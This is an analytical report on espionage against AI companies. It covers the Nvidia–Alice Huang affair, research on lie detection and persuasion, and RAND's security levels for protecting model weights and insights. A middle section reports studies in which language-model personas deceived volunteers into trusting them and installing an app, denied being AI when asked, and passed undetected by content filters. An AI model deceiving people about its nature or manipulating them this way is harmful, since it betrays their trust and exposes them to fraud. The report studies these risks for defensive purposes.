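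After John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, spoke publicly about the case on 5 December, the New York Times reported that he had "broadly confirmed" Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence (quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties*, 2026). Donald Clarke, who writes about Chinese law, disagreed in *No, New York Times* (2026). He quoted Ratcliffe as saying that Chinese law requires any Chinese national to share information with the intelligence services, and objected that by this reasoning Ratcliffe would have confirmed such ties for every Chinese national. Clarke is right about the quoted words, because a duty that applies to more than a billion people gives no reason to suspect one of them more than another.

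The columnist Jim Geraghty thinks the argument about Alice Huang's formal status misses the point. In *Enough With the Implausible 'Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy' Spin*, Geraghty (2026) argued that if she was reporting to the Chinese government, she was "a de facto spy", whether or not anyone had trained her. He also thought Ratcliffe would not have briefed the eight most senior lawmakers on intelligence unless the threat was serious, as Davis (2026) reported in *Trump spy chief's truth bomb reveals 'de facto' scandal*.

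Geraghty's definition makes sense for a company, which loses the same information whether it goes through a trained officer or a talkative acquaintance. But the definition is conditional, so it doesn't settle the facts about Alice Huang. The briefing is also weak evidence, because one of the world's most valuable companies had already lost its chief executive over the story, and senior lawmakers would have wanted a briefing even if the intelligence was thin.

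The reports are easier to reconcile if one allows that a businesswoman may be in contact with an intelligence service without acting on its orders, and may report on someone without obtaining secrets. Unnamed officials have described such contact but have reportedly found no evidence that she acted on orders, and nobody has publicly shown that she passed on a secret. As of early December no prosecutor had charged her. In a case that does not concern the affair, the Justice Department charged an executive who had worked with Megaspeed on 8 December over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to Holt (2026), in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*.

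#### The testimony of 1 and 3 December

Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors on 1 December. In a written opening statement, he said he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and had not thought she was a spy. He publicly acknowledged a relationship with her for the first time. He apologised for his affairs in general but did not explicitly say she was one of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). According to the New York Times, he had already told Nvidia's board that he had been intimate with her.

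He also said that the US government had never warned him about her in a defensive briefing, which it gives to people whom a foreign service may be targeting. If this is accurate, and if intelligence agencies had concluded that she was working against him, they watched the relationship without telling the person best placed to end it. They may have had reasons, such as protecting a source, but a company can't assume that the government will warn it.

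Lawmakers then focused on his devices. According to Davis, he admitted having left Alice Huang alone with his phone and laptop. *Lawmakers raise new concerns ahead of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (Boggs, 2026) reported that his answers on the subject raised new concerns before his next appearance. Nobody has shown that she touched either device. But a few minutes alone with an executive's laptop could yield more than years of conversation, and Jensen Huang would not necessarily know if she had taken anything. His statement that he never gave her secrets therefore does not rule out that she obtained some from his devices.

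The conditions of Jensen Huang's House interview also limit how far his answers can be relied on. Only four lawmakers took part, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, did not expect Huang to testify under oath, though lying to Congress is a crime even without an oath. Meeks said Trump had sent Huang a notice the night before restricting what he could discuss, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang tells Congress he never gave secrets* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

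On 3 December he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators of both parties questioned him about chip smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

The evidence about the chips is also in dispute. Jensen Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips to China. A week earlier, Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips had turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Stanciuc reported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left the company more than a year ago (Viviani, 2026, *Megaspeed*). A customer who wants restricted chips has a commercial reason to get close to the supplier's chief executive, even if no intelligence service is involved. This motive could explain much of what the public knows about the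 relationship.

Security staff can ask an engineer about a new partner or an unreported gift, but they may find it harder to question a chief executive, even though he attracts far more attention than the secretaries whom the Stasi courted. Because he is their boss, only the board can insist on an answer. Nvidia's board announced its investigation ten days after the newspaper story.

### Claims of "sex warfare" in Silicon Valley

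The Nvidia story followed an October 2025 report in The Times of London that China and Russia were waging "sex warfare" to steal Silicon Valley's secrets. James Mulvenon of the consultancy Pamir told the newspaper that he was receiving large numbers of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women. A former counterintelligence official described a Russian woman who had married an American colleague at an aerospace company. The newspaper named neither of them.

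These claims come from people who know the field, but they are hard to test. A LinkedIn request is at most the start of an approach, and many strangers who send flattering messages are running financial scams. Mulvenon advises companies on this kind of risk, so he may receive more of these messages than an ordinary engineer does, and he has a business reason to take them seriously. The story about the aerospace couple may be true, but outsiders cannot check it without names or a court case.

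Sceptics dispute the claims for different reasons. Aaron Brown, the former CIA officer, considers friendship a more common approach than romance. Trump complained that people call any beautiful woman from China a spy, and said nobody had proved that Alice Huang was one. He had pressed for Jensen Huang's return, so he had political reasons to play down the scandal, but he identified a real problem with the evidence. If observers treat a woman's looks and nationality as grounds for suspicion, they will report many innocent relationships and may overlook a recruiter who is a male friend, a former colleague or an investor.

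Even the Stasi recruited only a small share of its agents in the West through its Romeo spies. Tactics in Silicon Valley today may be different, but messages on a networking site are not enough to show that romance has become the main threat to AI companies.

### Stolen weights in the public record

No public case shows that an insider recruited through a relationship took a frontier model's weights. Ding stole designs and software documents. Alfozan is accused of recording conversations. The allegations about Alice Huang concern chips and influence.

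A single person with legitimate access to a model's weights can leak them, as two cases show. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Neither model was the most capable of its day, and nobody has linked either leak to a recruiter.

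The absence of a case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because successful spies can go undetected for years. Gabriele Gast's relationship with East German intelligence began in 1968, and police arrested her in 1990. Ana Montes spied for about 16 years. Even Ding, whose theft the judge called feeble, uploaded files for a year and a half before Google confronted him. Frontier weights have been worth a state's attention for only a few years. If a recruited employee copied a model's weights in 2024 and went undetected for as long as Montes did, the public would learn of it in about 2040.

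Stealing a copy of a model also leaves the original in place, just as Google still had its files after Ding took them. If a state ran the copy on its own computers, for its own analysts or researchers, the owner might never have a reason to investigate.

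## Experiments on trust, deception and AI-written relationships

Researchers can't run experiments on treason, but psychologists have measured how well people detect lies and how much doing a small favour makes people willing to do a larger one. More recently, computer scientists have tested whether a language model can win a stranger's trust over a week of messages. Building trust is the slow and expensive part of recruitment, so automating it cheaply could let a recruiter pursue more people.

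### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truth without a polygraph or other aid. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements, usually half of them lies. A statement lasted less than a minute, and the judges did not know the speakers.

On average the judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They believed 61 percent of the true statements and just over half of the lies, so lying made a speaker only a little less likely to be believed. Police officers, psychiatrists and others who deal with liars at work did no better than other people who judged the same statements. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, drew the same conclusion from 108 studies, and found that confident judges were no more accurate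 than hesitant ones. Bond and DePaulo later looked for individuals who were unusually good at detecting lies. The best scored about 75 percent, which was no better than lucky guessing would produce, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.

Talking to someone directly makes people more trusting. Judges who were in conversation with the speaker accepted about 65 percent of statements as true, compared with about 56 percent when the speaker was talking to somebody else. In direct comparisons, judges distinguished lies from truths correctly about 56 percent of the time when they had seen the speaker before and about 52 percent when they had not, but they also tended to believe familiar speakers more readily.

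People are probably even less suspicious in ordinary life, because friends seldom stop to ask whether a story is true, while judges in an experiment must decide after every statement. If a target had a 47 percent chance of disbelieving each lie, independently of the others, only about 4 percent of recruiters could tell five lies without being disbelieved (0.53⁵ ≈ 0.04), yet Söhler deceived Breitbach for years.

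According to research that Bond and DePaulo cite, people describing lies they have uncovered rarely mention the liar's manner. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. An employee who is sure he could sense a false friend is therefore relying on an ability that few people seem to have.

### Small requests before large ones

Recruiters often start with a harmless request, such as a trial report on trade. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, because agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), which pooled earlier experiments, found a correlation of only 0.17, even in the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, that correlation would correspond to 58.5 percent agreeing among those who received the small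 request first and 41.5 percent among those who did not. An effect of this size would help a recruiter who approaches many people, but it wouldn't let the recruiter predict how any one of them would respond.

The technique worked only when the request served a good cause, which fits Nevo's view that a skilled recruiter appeals to something the target already believes in. The delay between the two requests made no difference, so a recruiter could wait before making the second.

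The foot-in-the-door technique worked less well when the first request came with a reward. The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful, and a fee would give them another reason for having done it. But this explanation also predicts that a more demanding first favour would work better, and the pooled experiments did not show that. Both Mallory and Yeo's army officer were paid consultants, so the effect may explain little about them, and the hope of more money could account for their behaviour just as well.

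The reverse technique starts with a large request and retreats to a small one, as a Boy Scout did when he sold Cialdini chocolate. Its effect was about as weak, with a correlation of 0.15, and it worked only if the second request came soon after the first, so it is less suited to a long courtship.

### How scam compounds use language models

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studies romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals build a romance or friendship by text and then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in such scams and five scam victims. Of the workers, 115 had held low-level jobs, and most of these were trafficking victims. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

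The work resembles the recruitment cycle. Junior workers send many messages, ask about each person's job, family and finances, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They spend weeks or months gaining the trust of the rest, then hand them to senior staff who ask for money. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on making first contact and building trust.

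The researchers interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, and also used ChatGPT to adjust the tone or translate the text into languages they did not speak. Face-swapping software let several workers share one persona on short video calls.

Nobody described a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. This would matter less to an intelligence service, whose officers are expensive to train and employ. The syndicates left the final request to their most skilled people because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. An intelligence service would have the same reason for caution.

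### A week of messages with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues then tested the trust-building stage on volunteers, mostly from a university community. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. They believed the study was about online relationships, and texted each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program that wrote its messages with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, delayed its replies, made typing mistakes and kept summaries of earlier conversations. The participants did not know that one partner was an AI.

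Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. The AI began with small talk and moved on to hobbies and childhood memories. On the fourth day it claimed to be ill to win sympathy, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve an app. On the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

Afterwards, the participants rated both partners on standard questionnaires, which included questions such as whether they could confide in each one. They trusted the AI more overall. If people trusted both equally, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in 100 such experiments. The AI did best on emotional trust. It also scored higher on reliability, but that difference could more easily be due to chance.

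Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, and one called talking to it "almost addictive". Another suspected that it was an AI and asked, but believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, which made oddities that people had overlooked or explained away look like obvious signs.

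In the most quoted result, which concerns the app, 46 percent of participants did what the AI asked and 18 percent did what the human partner asked. With 22 participants, that is about ten people compared with four. Because the same people answered both requests, the strength of the result depends on how many said yes to both partners, which Gressel and colleagues do not report. By a standard exact test, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI.

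The requests also differed, because the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own cover story. Some participants may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners were doing the study as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice and work under threat. The trust ratings are therefore stronger evidence than the compliance figures. They suggest that a model can keep up a warm relationship for a week, but not that it would outperform an experienced recruiter.

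The companies' safeguards did little to prevent this. Gressel and colleagues gave the same sort of persona to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each directly whether it was AI. None ever said it was. Three commercial content filters also failed to identify any of 250 invented romance-baiting conversations as scams. OpenAI's filter flagged about 19 percent of them, but only through errors such as classifying friendly teasing as harassment. Most messages in such conversations are friendly, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has no reason to flag them.

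### Related studies in 2026

No replication of the week-long experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Some later work treats its findings as more certain than they are. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), for instance, presents the compliance figures as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators.

Other researchers have used models in place of human victims. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analysed 18,648 conversations in which one model played the scammer and another the target. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play a seller who offers a free item and asks for the delivery fee in advance. The same model played the buyer, and 61 percent of 1,200 conversations ended in payment. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. These results show that models will run a scam cheaply, but they are weaker evidence of how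 people would respond.

Of the four types of buyer in Squire's study, only the guarded one, who wanted an identity that could be looked up, put up much resistance. Even then, the most willing sellers succeeded by inventing names and phone numbers. This suggests that employees who want to protect themselves need to check a stranger's identity through a source the stranger did not supply, such as an institution's published phone number. Such a check has limits, though, since David Zheng's invitation led to a real talk at a real university.

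*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared 263 people who took advice from either a person or a model without knowing which, but the experiment lasted only about 40 minutes. There seem to be no controlled studies of AI-written professional approaches, such as a false consultant who builds a relationship with an engineer over weeks. This gap is serious because professional cover is common in the court cases.

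### From volunteers to AI company employees

The volunteers risked almost nothing, while an engineer who knowingly copies model weights risks prison and the end of a career, and may also believe that the theft would do harm. The partners in the experiment had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had good reason to think the app was safe. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. A week of friendly texting also shows little about whether a model could sustain a relationship for months, when the target might want to meet.

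Scammers can also choose their victims by contacting huge numbers of people and pursuing the lonely and trusting ones. But only a few employees may be able to copy a model's weights, and they may be neither lonely nor trusting.

The experiment is more relevant to insiders who don't know they are helping an attacker. Installing an app for a friend is close to what an attacker might want from an engineer, because a malicious app could steal passwords or login tokens. A researcher might likewise chat about a training technique with someone who seems interested. In both cases the request looks harmless to the target, as it did in the study.

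### Which stages a model could take over

Suppose a state wanted to spend 15 minutes a day texting each of 1,000 employees at an AI company. This would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. A large intelligence service could already afford that, but finding 31 officers who write like native speakers, can discuss machine learning and will stay patient for months is harder. A language model could supply those skills, which would probably matter more than the money it saved. It could also extend the effort to former staff, assistants and relatives.

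| Stage | What a model could plausibly do for many targets | What probably still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Sort public profiles and research papers | Deciding whom to pursue |
| Assessing | Hold first conversations and note grievances | Confirming what access someone really has |
| Developing | Keep up daily messages for weeks | Meeting the target, giving gifts or introductions |
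| Recruiting | Make small or disguised requests | Asking someone openly to break the law |
| Handling | Send routine messages and reassurance | Paying the source safely, collecting a drive, dealing with panic |

Only the developing stage has direct experimental support, from a one-week study of 22 people. The conclusions about the other stages are inferences from the scam interviews and the earlier cases. Models have improved greatly since that study, so they may soon be able to do tasks that still need a person.

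Meetings and payments are probably the hardest parts of recruitment to automate, and recruiters and sources have often exposed themselves to detection there, as Xu, Mallory and Yeo did when they travelled. An intelligence service that used models for the early stages could approach many more people before it had to send anyone to meet them. If it only wanted a password or a conversation about research, it might not have to send anyone.

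## Expert threat models and the security that AI companies report

No recruited employee is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, so companies preparing for such a theft must rely largely on expert judgement. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights introduced a scale of five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states. A second RAND study, in 2026, extended the scale to algorithmic insights. AI companies have described some of their protections, but seldom in enough detail for outsiders to place them on the scale.

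### How RAND consulted its experts

The 2024 report draws on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security in government, six were prominent in the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. Only two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers used the interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights. They kept a method if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. They had already sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC.

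| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate or industrial spies; also a disgruntled employee |
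| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agency on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation |

OC4 and OC5 operations include specialists in recruiting human sources. RAND thought the leading states could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

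The experts estimated how feasible each method is for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score roughly represents how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, taking into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so getting a useful password from an employee counts even if a lot of hacking has to follow.

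A score for one operation understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose each approach to an employee had a 5 percent chance of success, independently of the others. A service that approached 20 employees would then have a 64 percent chance of recruiting at least one:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The 5 percent figure is only illustrative. Real approaches are also not independent, because one employee who reports a suspicious contact can alert the other 19.

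Experts saw the tentative scores, proposed changes and later argued about them in person at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers therefore set the final scores by judging where opinion centred, rather than by calculating a mean. They overruled an expert only where the evidence plainly contradicted the expert's view, for example if the expert called a method impossible for a class of attacker that had already used it.

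### Methods that work through people

Five of the 38 methods fall under human intelligence: bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, organisational leverage, and organisationally approved access. The first category covers an employee who does a friend a favour, one whose grievance the adversary has encouraged, and one who accepts money to try a "demo product" without realising it is harmful.

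An adversary can use organisational leverage to influence a company rather than a single employee. It might invest in an AI company and then promote a partnership that gives another institution access to the AI company's systems. The company might never realise what had happened. An investor whom the whole company wants to please can influence it much as a patron who helps an engineer's career can influence that engineer. With organisationally approved access, by contrast, some of the company's executives cooperate knowingly, perhaps for payment.

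Personal relationships also help an adversary use methods that RAND lists elsewhere, such as eavesdropping and tampering with devices outside the office. Encryption only partly protects a laptop in a home that an adversary can enter. A hidden camera can record the owner typing the password, which can then unlock a copy of the drive.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers on human intelligence operations varied widely. They also agreed more about what amateurs and criminals could do than about what states could do. The estimates for a state that recruits an employee are therefore among the least settled. The experts did agree that insiders in general were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort.

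Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report a starker result from the 2026 study, whose participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. These threats are feasible for a hobbyist with $1,000 as well as for an intelligence service because an attacker needs little skill to benefit from many of the leaks. They depend on the defender's mistakes, such as an employee who talks too freely or a former employee who takes know-how to a new job.

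RAND gives a reason to think that the 2024 scores are too low, at least for states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew about had never become public, so an estimate based only on published cases would miss most of them. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but it fits the long careers of spies such as Gast and Montes.

### What RAND recommends for staff with access to weights

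Each security level should withstand the attacker class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also needs all the measures in SL1 and SL2.

At SL1, new employees receive basic security training. At SL2, the training becomes regular and covers manipulation by strangers, and the security team tests staff with fake phishing messages. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore fully meet SL2 and still have little protection against an engineer working for a handler.

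The threat model first includes insiders at SL3. At that level, a company checks the background of every employee, and every six months it extensively screens those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. Staff learn to recognise when someone is approaching them and how to report it. To support the emphasis on reporting, RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Employees also sign a statement about the consequences of a breach and know that the company monitors what they do with the weights.

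SL3 also limits how many people have access to the weights, and so how many are worth recruiting. No more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, in a room where they cannot bring in or remove storage devices. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out.

One version of that system gives each researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month and caps the number of accounts at, for example, 50. RAND warns that a thief could save space by copying only four bits, or half a byte, of each weight, and that the result might still perform well. For a model with one trillion weights, that comes to:

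10¹² weights × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

A single recruited researcher who used his whole quota to steal the weights would need 500 months, or almost 42 years. All 50 account holders together would need ten months. If a quarter of the weights were enough to be dangerous, which RAND considers possible for some designs, one researcher would still need more than ten years. One of the 20 people who can make copies would be more useful to a recruiter, but even that person would need help, because each authorised copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

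RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. It describes insiders as having far fewer resources than an outside group but much better access. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service has both that access and a state's resources. By RAND's definitions, the operation behind him belongs in OC4 or OC5, so a company that has reached SL3 should not assume that it is safe from him.

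RAND proposes two programmes for SL4. Everyone who uses the company's internal network would follow rules similar to those the US government applies to people who handle classified data. Those with direct access to the weights would follow stricter rules modelled on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. This stricter programme would involve some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The company would also test employees' integrity periodically. RAND admits that nobody is sure how well such tests predict behaviour, but says that some forms have deterred misconduct.

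Two other SL4 measures deal with people whom ordinary staff may hesitate to question. The company vets its investors, and it tells employees whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official of giving illegitimate access. SL3 has no comparable measures, so an employee who suspected the chief executive would have to report it to the company's leadership.

At SL5, nobody works alone with the weights. Senior officials and others who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support, partly to make them harder to threaten. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

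The experts largely accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a company could not secure its weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

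### Why know-how is harder to contain

For the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The study lists 44 methods of stealing algorithmic insights. Thirty-eight come from the framework for weights, and the other six are new: poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks insights, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, exploiting former employees, and elicitation.

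Elicitation means steering an apparently innocent conversation so that the other person reveals information without ever learning that anyone wanted it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say AI researchers are good targets because their profession values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer regards as secret. Conferences provide opportunities for this, and the dinners and receptions around them make people less cautious.

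Unlike weights, an insight usually exists in several places, so a thief can copy the code, steal a document or talk to a developer. Engineers and other staff may also need to know the technique to use it, and a recruiter could befriend any of them.

Valuable insights are also no harder to steal than minor ones. The participants' example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It was one of the field's most important ideas, yet it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company therefore can't protect itself by identifying and securing a few very large secrets.

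An insight can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who lacked the means to use an insight could still sell it to someone who had them. Some insights, however, lose their value within weeks because another laboratory discovers them too.

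The study also lists seduction as a separate method, which the 2024 report had mentioned only in passing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the small world of frontier research and its social events give foreign services opportunities to use it. They support this with a 2010 magazine history of honey traps and cite no case from an AI company. The argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from Cold War cases such as the Romeo spies.

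The five levels for insights supplement those for weights. A company can choose a different level for each, and might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

| Level | Main staff measures for weights (2024) | Main additions for insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security training for new employees | Confidentiality agreements that name insights |
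| 2 | Regular training and fake phishing messages | Sharing only with teams that need the research; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Background checks; six-monthly screening of those with access | Spot checks; software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Reliability programme and integrity tests | Reporting of relationships; approval of foreign travel; compulsory holidays; searches on leaving |
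| 5 | Bodyguards; nobody works alone | Security-cleared staff only; no remote work; possibly living on site |

Whistleblower protections can also help defend against spies. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a recruiter can pose as a journalist to an employee who thinks his company hides too much. An employee who can raise that concern inside the company without fear of punishment has less reason to meet the journalist.

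Compulsory holidays can help expose an insider because whoever covers the employee's job for two weeks may notice files or permissions that make no sense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest "canary traps" at level 4, in which the company gives different people slightly different versions of a secret document. If a version leaks, the company can tell whose it was.

The measure that comes closest to addressing relationship-based recruitment is the level 4 reporting rule, which requires staff who know the most sensitive insights to disclose all relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. Level 3 has no such rule, even though it is the first level that deals with insiders. The rule is also short and leaves open what should happen to an employee who reports a new partner. This matters because Lonetree's unreported contacts gave him something to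 hide before anyone asked him for secrets.

Under Level 5, researchers could discuss protected insights only in approved places, so they could not discuss them at home. Only people cleared by a single government would have access to the insights, and the company would not routinely share them with foreign staff. Travel to risky places would need senior approval, and the company might require some people to live at or beside the site, partly to limit their unsupervised contact with outsiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that Level 5 would severely restrict how a company operates, and they do not recommend that any particular company adopt it. The levels describe what protection a company would probably need if it wanted to keep a given insight from a given attacker.

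Some of the measures, such as building a shielded facility or putting staff through government clearance, take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise any company that might need the upper levels to start planning before it is sure it will. But they regard level 3 as within the range of what defence contractors already do.

### How far to trust the experts

Structured consultation is a good way to list the routes an attacker could take to the weights. Thirty-two people with different jobs will think of more routes than one company's security team, and some of them know about unpublished attacks. Their agreement on the lower levels also gives companies a reasonable minimum. If nearly everyone thinks that an AI developer should train its staff and control who can copy its weights, a developer that does neither needs a good reason.

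Expert judgment is a much weaker way to estimate how often something will happen. Neither RAND study had figures on how many AI employees foreign services have approached, or how many agreed to help. The scoring in the 2026 study is also a problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that experts rated the feasibility of each method on a binary scale, and that the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a score from 1 to 5. If 18 of 20 experts think an attack is feasible, it gets a high score, whether they expect it to work half the time or once in 50 attempts. A high score for human intelligence therefore means that the experts widely agreed it was feasible, not that most approaches would succeed.

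The choice of participants also affects the result. Only three of the 20 participants in the 2026 study had expertise in human intelligence attacks, so the emphasis on that threat did not come only from specialists promoting their own subject. But only one participant had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the people who would be subject to travel approvals and searches had little part in designing them.

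Participants' professional backgrounds also seem to have shaped their opinions. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly called them essential. Both groups may be right about the attackers they have dealt with, but averaging their answers would not show which kind of attacker an AI company faces.

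Nobody has tested the security levels against real thefts. A test would require a reliable record of which companies, at known levels, had lost secrets, and successful spies hide their thefts. "SL3" is therefore best understood as a description of the measures a company has put in place, and whether they would stop a determined insider is a matter of judgement.

### What AI companies have disclosed

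OpenAI's measures are known mainly from the press. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened security over fears of foreign spying. OpenAI had introduced a policy called "information tenting", under which only approved staff could know about certain projects. While it was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company also kept some technology on computers isolated from other networks and used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. It had hired Dane Stuckey from the defence contractor Palantir to run information security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, had joined its board in 2024.

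Of these measures, formal compartments appear at level 3 of RAND's framework for insights, while biometric entry and isolated systems appear at level 4. The levels are cumulative, so a company can have fingerprint readers on its doors and still fall short of level 3. The newspaper did not report whether OpenAI also screened staff repeatedly or asked them about their relationships. Prosecutors later alleged that an OpenAI engineer, who was already past the doors, hid a recorder in a conference room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify that risk as surveillance from inside a building, and note that a recorder is most useful where people discuss insights, which may not be where the company stores them.

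Anthropic's share-offering documents warned investors about job applicants with false identities and pressure on existing staff. These warnings are useful evidence that the company takes the threat seriously, but they provide little information about its defences, because companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves if something goes wrong.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the protection of a model to the harm the model could do. The ASL-3 standard applies, among other cases, to models that could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, about a week before first applying ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. It defined them, in effect, as people who had access to systems that process model weights or could request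 it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that a company should not quietly lower a requirement just before having to meet it. He also pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered. The timing does look bad. A thief would most like to recruit an insider with access to the weights, and RAND's SL3 explicitly includes such people, giving a senior member of the research team as its example.

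The amendment mattered less for state espionage than for theft by an employee who acted alone or stole for a criminal group or a competitor. The earlier version had already excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, including through compromised insiders, so an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service was outside the standard both before and after the change. Anthropic justified excluding states by arguing that ASL-3 models would not add much to what a state could already do. That argument concerns weapons and does not address the commercial and military value of the model itself. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

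The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly. It recommended protection broadly in line with SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate such research. Using a public scale makes the policy easier to compare with others. It also exposes a weakness, because RAND does not count insiders among the threats at SL2. Google may well do more than its framework recommends, but the SL2 recommendation alone does not imply protection against a recruited employee.

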